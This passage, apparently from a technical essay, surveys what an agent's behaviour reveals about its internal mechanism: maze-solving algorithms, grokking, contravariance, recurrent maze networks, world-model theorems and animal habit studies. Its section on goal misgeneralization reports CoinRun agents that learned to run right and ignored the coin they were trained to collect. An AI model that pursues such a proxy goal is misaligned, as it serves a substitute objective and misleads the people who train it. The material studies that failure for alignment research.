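There is no such theorem for programs in general. Even the shortest program for a task may not be unique. For example, x+x and 2\*x both double a number and are equally short, but one adds and the other multiplies. The shortest program also depends on the programming language. If a language has a built-in sorting command, the shortest sorting program is just that command, whatever method the command uses. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given behaviour, so an observer usually couldn't tell whether an agent's program was the shortest. Automata avoid these problems because a state only records which future behaviour is still possible, whereas a program's intermediate steps can be organised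 in many ways that produce the same result.

### Trading memory for time

The shortest program for a task is often very slow. A program that plays chess perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game is short, but it would take far too long to choose its first move. Limits on size and running time therefore tend to exclude different mechanisms, as another maze shows.

Suppose an agent has to take the shortest route between any two cells in a fixed maze of 100 by 100 cells. It could store a map and search it before each journey. The map takes about two bits per cell, or 2.5 kilobytes, but the search may have to examine all 10,000 cells. Or it could store a table of the best next move for every pair of current cell and destination. The table has 100 million entries and takes about 25 megabytes, but the agent then needs only one look-up per move. A limit of one megabyte would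 rule out the table, and a limit of 1,000 steps before the first move would rule out the search on longer journeys.

If both size and running time are limited, the agent could combine stored directions with search. It could store directions from every cell to 100 landmarks, which takes about 250 kilobytes, and search only the hundred or so cells around its destination for the nearest landmark. Some of its routes would be longer than necessary. Xu asked how much "cached optimization", meaning search done beforehand, heuristics can contain. In this maze, they can contain all of the search if there is enough memory, but with less memory the agent has to do more of it while running.

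So a limit on running time can make search less likely. A neural network with a fixed number of layers has such a limit, because it can perform only a certain number of steps in sequence before it gives an output. Hubinger and colleagues use this trade-off between size and running time to explain when they expect training to produce search. Some tasks avoid the trade-off. In the counter game, for example, the remainder rule is both shorter and faster than search.

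### Does training favour small mechanisms?

These limits help only if something imposes them. Developers choose the number of weights in a network before training, and they usually choose enough to hold many different mechanisms. Training could still favour the more efficient ones, and some of the best evidence that it does comes from *grokking*. In grokking, a network first gets all its training examples right but nearly all other examples wrong. After much more training, it starts to get the others right too.

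*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between two kinds of circuit, where a circuit is any internal mechanism that produces the network's answers. A memorising circuit works like a lookup table for the training examples. A generalising circuit computes the answer and also works on new examples. Developers often train networks with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which favours circuits that can give confident answers with small weights. Varma and colleagues call such circuits *efficient*. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn, the network will memorise first and then gradually replace the memorising circuit with the generalising one.

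This explanation predicts that memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each additional example is one more thing to memorise, whereas the generalising circuit already handles it. At some *critical dataset size*, the two circuits should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this mainly on small networks that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained some networks on random answers, which have no pattern to learn. As predicted, these networks needed larger weights when they had more examples to memorise. The number of examples did not affect the size of the weights in networks that used the generalising circuit.

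The researchers also predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. To test the first, they took networks that had learned the task perfectly from all the examples and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining examples fell almost to zero, whatever the strength of the weight decay. They called this *ungrokking* and also found it on other tasks. Someone who tested the network only on the subset would presumably not have noticed memorisation taking over. The second prediction was that some networks trained on subsets near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits. This clearly happened in at least six of 200 training runs, including one that ended with 83% accuracy on new examples.

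Later work found similar thresholds. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that below a critical dataset size, models trained on this kind of addition only memorise. Above it, models generalised sooner with more data, after 500 training steps instead of 3,500. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) varied model size and found that larger models needed less data to generalise. If a shortage of space forced networks to generalise, we would expect larger models to need more data. But this paper measured generalisation by accuracy on new examples and did not identify the circuit inside the models.

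A network with small weights isn't necessarily a short program, so these results also don't show that training favours Altair's kind of simplicity. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suspect that ordinary training has a similar but weaker effect. They also expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with different efficiencies, so there may be no sharp switch from one mechanism to another. The circuit that replaced memorisation in the addition task uses trigonometry, not search. Pressure against lookup tables favours a more economical mechanism, but that mechanism may well be a formula rather than a search.

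### Do harder tasks admit fewer solutions?

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, and the more alike two successful networks will be. They called this the *contravariance principle* and used it to explain why artificial networks trained on tasks such as recognising objects often resemble parts of the brain. One version of the claim is certainly true. If a harder task consists of an easier one plus extra requirements, it can't have more solutions, because every solution to it also solves the easier task.

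Cao and Yamins stated the principle informally. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves precise versions of it for networks built from standard layers. The paper calls two networks *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear formula, possibly with an added constant, converts the activations of one into those of the other. The networks are *strongly aligned* if their individual neurons match, apart from order and scale. The paper measures a task's difficulty at a layer by the smallest number of neurons whose nonlinear effect a network of that design must use to succeed at the task.

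They first show that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, each neuron the task requires in the earlier layer must match a neuron in the other network. Suppose each neuron outputs zero until its input becomes positive and then passes the input on. It then puts a kink in the next layer's activations at the point where it switches on. A linear formula can't remove or move a kink, so the networks' kinks must be in the same places. If the task requires 90 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least those 90 have a match in the other network.

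A further theorem starts from weak alignment at the last layer alone and works backwards through the network. It requires each layer to be *minimal*, which roughly means having no redundant neurons. The theorem has exceptions, but weights chosen at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of producing one. Training doesn't choose weights this way, and although Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it should lead to the exceptions, they leave the question open. Nayebi had also proved a related result about the memories of minimal agents, without limiting how complicated the translation between them could be.

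Observers who see only that two networks choose the same actions can't be sure that the theorem applies, because it doesn't start from behavioural equivalence in that sense. The networks can choose the same action for every input while giving the alternatives quite different scores, and there may be no linear formula that connects those scores.

They would also have to know that both networks are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still need to test this, but they suspect that real networks use a moderate or large share of the neurons in each layer. They point out that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the added neurons are not all idle. But a network can use most of its neurons and still compute the same thing in several places. Researchers could find out how few neurons are enough by removing some or by retraining narrower networks.

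The experimental evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, several times on the same tasks. On harder tasks, the networks' activity became more similar but their weights became more different. Yamins and Nayebi say this fits their theory, since networks can perform the same computation even if their neurons are reordered or rescaled, or if spare neurons are added. The possibility of spare neurons counts against minimality, though. Training on several logic gates at once also narrowed the range of explanations for Méloux and colleagues' small networks, as the principle would suggest, but only up to a point.

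Whether a harder task helps identify the mechanism also depends on what makes it harder. Adding a single loop to a maze can distinguish the wall follower from the searcher, but enlarging a loop-free maze doesn't, even though it takes more moves to solve.

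## Varied environments, as tests and as training

Besides complicated goals, Xu's conjectures required a "sufficiently diverse environment". Variety in either testing or training can strengthen the inference from behaviour to mechanism. An observer can learn more about an existing agent by testing it in varied environments. If two candidate mechanisms would produce different behaviour in some environment, running the agent there rules out at least one of them. Varied training changes the agent itself, because training alters mechanisms that perform badly. A test in a maze with a loop would reveal that an agent follows walls but wouldn't change it, whereas training in such mazes might replace wall following with another mechanism.

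Extra environments help mainly by raising the chance that one of them separates the rival mechanisms, as a single loop did for the wall follower and the searcher. Suppose one environment in a thousand would do so. An observer who knows what to look for needs only one test, while one who picks environments at random needs 693 for an even chance of hitting such an environment and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

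Rare environments are less useful in training. If success earns the same reward in every environment, an agent that fails in one in a thousand loses only 0.1% of its average reward, so correcting the fault would barely improve its score.

Varied environments could also be used instead of the cap on description length to exclude lookup tables. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* points out that for any finite table, there may be a larger environment class in which the table does badly because it has no entries for the new histories. One could therefore ask which agents still do well as the class grows. Mathematicians have worked out much of what happens when the class contains every maze.

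### Searching every maze

Lothar Budach proved in a 1978 paper that no finite automaton can search every maze. The automaton may have any fixed number of internal states, and it can distinguish north from south and detect which sides of its cell are open. Each such automaton still fails to fully explore some finite maze, and it would never find a goal in the part it misses.

In an endless open field, every cell looks the same, so an automaton with ten states must return to an earlier state within ten moves. From then on it repeats the same moves, either circling or drifting along a strip in one direction. Finite mazes are harder to analyse because walls interrupt this pattern. *Graph Exploration by Automata* (Ilcinkas, 2004) explains that the proofs for them still use the same weakness: the automaton's behaviour becomes periodic, and one can build a cycle that traps it. The wall follower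 that circles the open ring forever is a simple example.

An observer who somehow knew that a deterministic agent solved every maze could therefore conclude that its memory was not fixed. But the agent would need very little beyond a fixed memory. Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen showed in 1978 that a finite automaton can search any maze if it has two pebbles to drop and pick up again. One pebble is not enough. They also showed that an agent without pebbles can search any maze with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells. *Algorithms for maze searching* explains that so little can be enough because the agent has to visit every cell but doesn't have to remember which cells it has visited, as long as it never gets stuck in an endless loop.

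One way to do this is to join up the free-standing pieces of wall that make wall following fail, so that it works again. The agent finds the lowest point of each piece (the leftmost one if there are several) and imagines a wall running straight down from there to the next piece. These imaginary walls join all the pieces without cutting off any cell, because each one leads to a piece that reaches lower still. Before going through a gap, the agent checks whether an imaginary wall crosses it by walking up to the piece above, going round it and comparing heights. It only has to store a few heights and distances, which take seven bits each in a maze of 100 by 100 cells, compared with 10,000 bits for the searcher's record. In the open ring of the nine-cell maze, the imaginary wall falls between SW and S, so the agent would reach C in ten moves, not counting detours to measure.

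Networks of passages without compass directions are harder to explore. According to Ilcinkas, no finite team of cooperating finite automata can explore all of them, so no fixed number of pebbles is enough. In 2005 Omer Reingold proved that logarithmic memory, meaning memory proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, is still enough if every passage can be walked in both directions. His algorithm treats the network as a different one, in which a short route joins any two connected places. It tries all the short routes one at a time and has to store only the current one. *Space Lower Bounds for Graph Exploration via Reduced Automata* proves that an agent needs logarithmic memory if it also has to stop when it has finished, even if it has a pebble.

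A deterministic agent therefore needs memory to solve the widest possible variety of mazes, but it doesn't need depth-first search. None of these methods keeps a record of visited cells or a route back to the start. An agent that chooses its exits by coin flips needs no memory, because it eventually reaches the goal of any finite maze with probability one. An observer who recorded only success would have no evidence of memory even after testing the agent on every maze, but anyone who watched its route could soon tell from its wandering that it was choosing at random.

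### Networks that outgrow their training mazes

Neural networks can solve mazes far larger than those they were trained on. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained networks to turn a picture of a maze into a picture of the route. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so researchers can give them more computation by running more iterations. The block received the original maze at every iteration. During training, it often started from a half-finished solution, which made it less likely to learn steps that worked only at a particular iteration.

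All the training mazes were loop-free and measured 9 by 9 pixels, which is five cells a side. The networks solved 97% of mazes of 59 by 59 pixels and 74% of mazes of 201 by 201. They got a single pixel wrong on 20 of the 100 mazes at that size, and never more than seven. Bansal and colleagues also give an example of a maze of 801 by 801 pixels, which took 20,000 iterations to solve. When they replaced a network's activations partway through with those from a different maze, it recovered and solved the original maze.

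Solving larger loop-free mazes doesn't show that such a network has learned to search, because other methods also work on mazes without loops. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, therefore varied other features of the mazes when they tested Bansal's network and a similar one by another group. With enough iterations, Bansal's network solved every loop-free test maze up to 99 by 99 pixels. Its accuracy fell rapidly once the mazes had loops, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not help.

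The wrong answers from Bansal's network were more informative than the right ones. *Dead-end filling* repeatedly blocks off any cell with only one open side, apart from the start and the goal. In a loop-free maze, this leaves only the route. But a cell on a loop never becomes a dead end, so loops stay in the answer. Knutson and colleagues ran this method on about 143,000 mazes with different sizes and numbers of loops, and Bansal's network gave the same output 98.8% of the time, including when that output was wrong. A depth-first search would have returned a single path, though not always the shortest.

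In the training mazes, the start was always a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open sides, the network's accuracy on the smallest mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them all. They conclude that the network learned dead-end filling only approximately. Earlier work they cite had found some evidence that the network's intermediate states also match the steps of dead-end filling.

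The two networks also differed internally in a way that their outputs did not show. After thousands of iterations, the other group's network always settled into one internal state, while Bansal's network usually kept alternating between two, as it did on 98 of 100 mazes of 59 by 59 pixels. The alternation did not affect whether it solved the mazes.

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on small mazes from which they had removed some walls at random. Removing each wall with a probability of only 1% greatly improved accuracy across the test mazes. Even at that rate, about 15% of the training mazes would have had at least one loop, because a loop-free maze of this size has 16 inner walls that could be removed. But as the researchers added more loops, the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and their answers no longer clearly matched any algorithm. Varied training apparently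 eliminated dead-end filling without producing a better general method.

### The coin at the end of the level

Training environments can vary widely and still fail to separate two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. The layouts of the 100,000 training levels were varied enough to teach the agent to move and dodge, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so no level separated "get the coin" from "go right". When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

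An observer who recorded only how often the agent got the coin could easily miss this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The replication suggests the small difference came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, an observer might conclude that the trained agent wants the coin but is clumsy.

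Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When just 2% of levels were randomised, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents learned to collect coins anywhere even when the coin's position varied only within the last 20% of the level during training. Limited variation was less effective in a maze version of the experiment, where the goal could appear anywhere within a region in one corner. The agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

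The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, rather than just going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to that estimate. So the critic and the part of the agent that chose actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

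The same researchers ran a test much like Hubinger and colleagues' thought experiment with red doors. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's design or the training method.

These experiments identify what an agent pursues in the behavioural sense. Langosco and colleagues say the experiments do not show that the agent contains an optimiser. A set of rules for running right and jumping over obstacles could produce the same behaviour.

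In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training in which separating levels are rare. They prove that an agent can come close to the best possible average reward and still pursue the wrong goal, because failures in rare levels hardly affect the average. They propose training to minimise worst-case *regret*, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. A rare level on which the agent does badly then counts in full. In grid worlds, existing methods that select training levels by regret were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, though they did not always find the best policy.

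### When a list of tasks grows too long

In the maze and coin experiments, added variety made the old mechanism fail. Variety can also change what a network learns even when the old mechanism would still have worked perfectly.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a simple prediction problem. Each task has a hidden list of eight weights, **w**. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers, **x**, and a target, *y* = **w** · **x** plus random noise. It then has to predict the target for the next **x**. The researchers trained networks on a fixed number of tasks and tested them on new ones.

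There are two different ways to make the prediction. One uses a list of all the training tasks and counts task *i* in proportion to exp(−*E*ᵢ / 2*σ*²), where *E*ᵢ is the total squared error of that task's weights on the examples and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. The variance here was 0.25, so a task whose total squared error is one larger than another's counts about 14% as much. The other way, *ridge regression*, needs no list and calculates weights directly from the examples, choosing the **w** that minimises the total squared error plus *σ*² times the squared length of **w**.

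The list gives the best possible predictions on the training tasks because it excludes all other tasks. This is true whether there are ten training tasks or a million, so testing on them can't reveal the list's weakness on new tasks, where ridge regression is the best method.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks predicted like the list and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above it, training on more examples of the same tasks made a network more like ridge regression, even though the list would have scored better in training. Just below it, more examples had the opposite effect.

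A limit on how many tasks the network can store precisely can't be the whole explanation, because the networks also did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the list that the researchers had tuned for those tasks. But limits on the mechanism do seem to matter. A smaller network switched earlier, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay, the penalty on large weights used in the grokking experiments, also lowered the threshold but made the network somewhat less accurate. When the researchers doubled the number of weights in each task from eight to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time. The space of possible tasks grows much faster than that, so the networks did not need training tasks that covered it.

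Two papers from 2025 suggest that the outcome depends on how long training lasts as well as on the number of training tasks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks. These first behaved like ridge regression and later specialised in the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues had seen a similar shift below their threshold. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such shifts as a trade-off between how well a method fits the training data and how complex it is. On their account, a network uses a simple general method early in training and can switch to a more complex one once enough data favours it.

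Raventós and colleagues compared only predictions, and left open how the networks compute them.

### Planning and habit in animals

Psychologists have long used changed environments to separate planning from habit. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them averse to the food by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. When the rats could press the lever again, no food came out, so they could not learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Rats with moderate training pressed less, but Adams found that rats with much longer training went on pressing. A rat that pressed less must have connected the lever with the food and the food with its new value. A rat that kept pressing was apparently acting from habit, although before the change it had behaved in much the same way.

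Changing the route works similarly. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) let rats learn three paths of different lengths to the same food. The two shorter paths shared their last stretch. When the researchers blocked that stretch, most rats came back from the block and took the longest path, without trying the other short one first. A rat that had learned only a ranking of the paths would have tried the second-shortest, which was also blocked.

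These tests need a change that is new to the animal, so researchers can use each one only a few times per animal. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task that can go on for hundreds of trials. In a simplified version, the agent chooses A or B and then enters one of two rooms, where it may or may not find a reward. A leads to the left-hand room 80% of the time, and B leads to the right-hand room 80% of the time. One room is more likely to hold a reward, and which room that is changes every so often. Suppose the agent chooses A, ends up in the right-hand room and finds a reward. An agent acting on simple habit will choose A again because A led to a reward, while an agent that plans will choose B because B is more likely to lead back to the right-hand room.

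*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan, 2015) used simulations to show that an agent can make the planner's choices without planning. The agent can learn to treat the last room and its outcome as a cue, with a fixed response to each combination. The table gives the agent's next choice under each strategy after it has chosen A, assuming each strategy uses only the latest trial.

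| After choosing A | Simple habit | Planner | Habit with four cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room, reward | A | A | A |
| Left room, no reward | B | B | B |
| Right room, reward | A | B | B |
| Right room, no reward | B | A | A |

The four-cue habit is a small lookup table that matches the planner's choice in every row. The agent never has to predict where A or B will lead. It learns over many trials that, after a reward in the right room, choosing B tends to bring another. Animals often train on such tasks for weeks, long enough to learn these responses. Akam and colleagues also simulated an agent that infers which room is currently better and responds to each conclusion out of habit, without planning.

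One way to tell the strategies apart is to change where A and B lead. If A suddenly leads mostly to the right room, a planner has to learn only that one fact, and all its choices then change together. An agent with the four-cue habit has to relearn its responses one by one. But an agent that met such reversals often enough could learn a larger set of cues that included them. Such a test can rule out a particular habit, but not every habit someone might later propose.

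### Valid directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran a modern version of the blocked-path test. They trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a street network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each journey consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the transformers had to predict the next direction. One transformer trained on shortest routes, another on the shortest routes under varying traffic conditions, and a third on random routes that eventually reached the stated destination.

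The networks gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time when asked for directions between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. The network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time. In all three networks, nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. These results alone do not show that the networks had learned the map.

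Vafa and colleagues use a made-up game to show why legal next moves are weak evidence that a program tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which can hold 1,000, and a move is legal as long as the column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may differ only in which moves will be legal hundreds of turns later, so a test has to look at longer continuations to distinguish them.

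The researchers based their measures on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which groups histories by the continuations they allow. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations, it should identify the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

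They also introduced detours to test whether the scores mattered in practice. At each turn, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a valid route to the destination.

| Trained on | Same situation, same continuations | Distinguishing continuations recognised | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
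| Shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Routes in varying traffic | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random wanderings | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The 69% success rate for the network trained on shortest routes is worse than it looks. Its training journeys averaged just under 40 turns. If the test journeys were about as long, roughly two thirds of them would have had no detour when the chance was 1% per turn, which suggests that the network recovered from very few of the detours it met. It had mostly seen people's best routes, so a single detour put it in a situation unlike anything in its training.

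The network trained on random wanderings handled disruption much better, reaching the destination by a valid route 97% of the time even when Vafa and colleagues replaced half its turns at random. They found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random players make bad moves that champions would avoid, so their games expose a network to the full range of possible moves.

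But even the sturdy network did not have a coherent map by the researchers' standard. They reconstructed the streets that its directions implied, adding false ones only when no real street would fit. The reconstructed map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether a few random slips could explain this, they inserted random errors at the same rate into directions from the true map. The map reconstructed from those directions was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's mistakes must have had some pattern. It had learned enough to handle thousands of detours, but half the time it still treated two routes to the same corner as leading to different places.

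## What theorems about competent agents prove

The Manhattan networks gave valid directions almost every time without having a coherent map. Broader or harder tasks might have required one, and several researchers have tried to prove that competence on some tasks does require particular internal properties. A *selection theorem* (a term John Wentworth used in a 2021 post) is a proof that any agent that performs well enough on a stated set of tasks must have a certain internal property. In most of the theorems so far, that property is a world model.

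### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat that controls a room's temperature. The theorem proves much less than the title, which implies that we can infer a regulator's mechanism directly from its behaviour. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model of the system because it assigns an action to each of the system's states.

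A constant policy also assigns an action to each state. Suppose a lamp flickers on and off at random, and a regulator can press a button that turns it off. If the regulator presses the button every second, the lamp becomes perfectly predictable. But the regulator does the same thing whether the lamp is on or off, so nobody could learn anything about the lamp from the regulator's policy.

Older results have a different weakness, because they explain an agent's behaviour with beliefs that need not match its real environment. In 1954, for example, Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if it had beliefs and maximised expected utility. Richens and colleagues point out that it may even be possible to fit beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random, for instance by supposing that it doesn't care what happens.

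### Adapting to a changed environment

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt avoided both problems in 2024 by asking what an agent must know about its environment to cope with changes in it. They proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a *causal* world model, which represents what causes what as well as what tends to follow what.

Richens and colleagues use cases like the following to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together when an agent presses a button. While the wiring stays the same, the agent can predict what the button will do without knowing whether the lamp sets off the buzzer or the buzzer sets off the lamp. But if an electrician disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know which sets off the other to predict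 whether the buzzer will still sound.

### Finding a probability from an agent's choices

The 2025 theorem is about new goals in the same environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and doesn't change over time. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any estimate of these *transition probabilities* with a known limit on its error.

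The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the *goal depth*, *n*. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent has a *goal-conditioned policy*, so its action depends on both the goal it receives and the history. It doesn't have to be optimal. If its *failure rate* is *δ*, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth *n* is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best policy achieves a goal 50% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's training or architecture.

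The proof is a procedure for working out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the opening between N and C in the nine-cell maze has a door that sticks, so that only 30% of attempts to go through it succeed. A researcher who doesn't know this number can give the agent an either-or goal:

- step east first, then get through the door at most *k* times in ten attempts, or
- step west first, then get through it more than *k* times in ten attempts.

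The agent has to commit with its first step, before it has tried the door. (A step into a wall still counts as an action.) After the first step, it can only keep going back to N and pushing, so its best first step is the one that corresponds to the more probable result.

| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | West |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | West |
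| 2 | 38% | 62% | West |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | East |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | East |

As the researcher raises *k*, an optimal agent switches from west to east when *k* reaches three. The switch comes at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average, so the door must open on roughly three attempts in ten. With 100 attempts, the agent would switch at 30, giving a more precise estimate. The researcher needs to see only the agent's first step each time, not any attempt to open the door. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the complete set of transition probabilities.

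A less competent agent may switch at the wrong point, but not far from the right one. With a failure rate of 0.4, the agent may choose the worse option only if it is at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. When *k* is two, east is the worse option but is 62% as likely to succeed as west, so the agent may already step east. When *k* is three, west is the worse option and is only 54% as likely to succeed as east, so the agent can't step west. It must therefore switch at two or three.

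### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate of a transition probability *P* is wrong by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

Each attempt at the door adds two sub-goals, returning to the door and the result of the attempt, and the first step adds one more, so a goal with 50 attempts has a depth of 101. If the outcome has a probability of 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error at this depth is at most 0.071. With 5,000 attempts, the depth is 10,001 and the error is at most 0.0071.

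Even a poor agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. If an agent's failure rate is 0.9, its chance of success can be as low as a tenth of the best possible. The largest possible error in its model falls from 0.22 at a depth of 101 to 0.022 at a depth of 10,001.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, the error at a depth of 101 can be as large as 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's requirements at this depth while treating the event as impossible.

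The error is zero for outcomes that are certain or impossible, which includes the outcome of every move in the original nine-cell maze. The researcher can give the agent a choice between two options: step east first and later reach C by going south from N, or step west first and later go south from N without reaching C. The second option is impossible, so any agent with a failure rate below 1 must step east. Asking one such question for each combination of starting cell, direction and destination, 324 in all, would reveal the complete map.

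### Agents with only immediate goals

When *n* is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no guarantee. Richens and colleagues therefore separately examined agents with only immediate goals, which are goals that depend only on the state right after the agent's first action. They proved that these agents don't need a world model.

Suppose the goal is for a lamp to be on at the next step, and the agent can press one of two buttons. It needs to know only which button is more likely to work. If they are equally likely to work, always pressing the left one is optimal whether the lamp lights 1% or 99% of the time, so nobody could recover that probability from the agent's policy. An optimal agent's choice shows only that the button it presses is at least as likely to work as the other.

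Goals such as "reach C eventually" also have a depth of 1 but are not immediate, so neither theorem covers an agent that can pursue only goals of this kind. In an ordinary maze with no time limit, such an agent doesn't need a map, because it could reach any destination by following a stored list of moves that passes through every cell. An agent's ability to reach any place is therefore weak evidence of a world model. The theorem requires goals where an early choice depends on what will happen later. The Manhattan networks had only single destinations as goals, so their incoherent maps don't contradict the theorem.

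### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

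| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's requirements. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents that did well on average. Asking about goals deeper than 50 helped little, probably because the agents themselves didn't know the probabilities more precisely. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a one-in-five chance from 100 attempts is typically off by about 0.03.

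These agents had explicit world models and used them to plan, but the procedure had access only to their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model when there is one. It doesn't test the more interesting case of whether agents trained without an explicit model also end up with one.

### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that sometimes do, as long as their failure rate is below one half. With a failure rate of one half or more, an agent could flip a coin to choose its first step. It would pick the better option half the time, so its chance of success would always be at least half the best possible, but its choices would contain no information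 about the door.

Cifuentes also shows that agents need to be competent at far fewer goals than the original proof required. The original proof uses goals of the form "at most *k* successes or more than *k*". Such a goal, written out in full, lists every acceptable sequence of successes and failures, about 10^15 of them for 50 attempts. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as getting through the door once or failing four times in a row.

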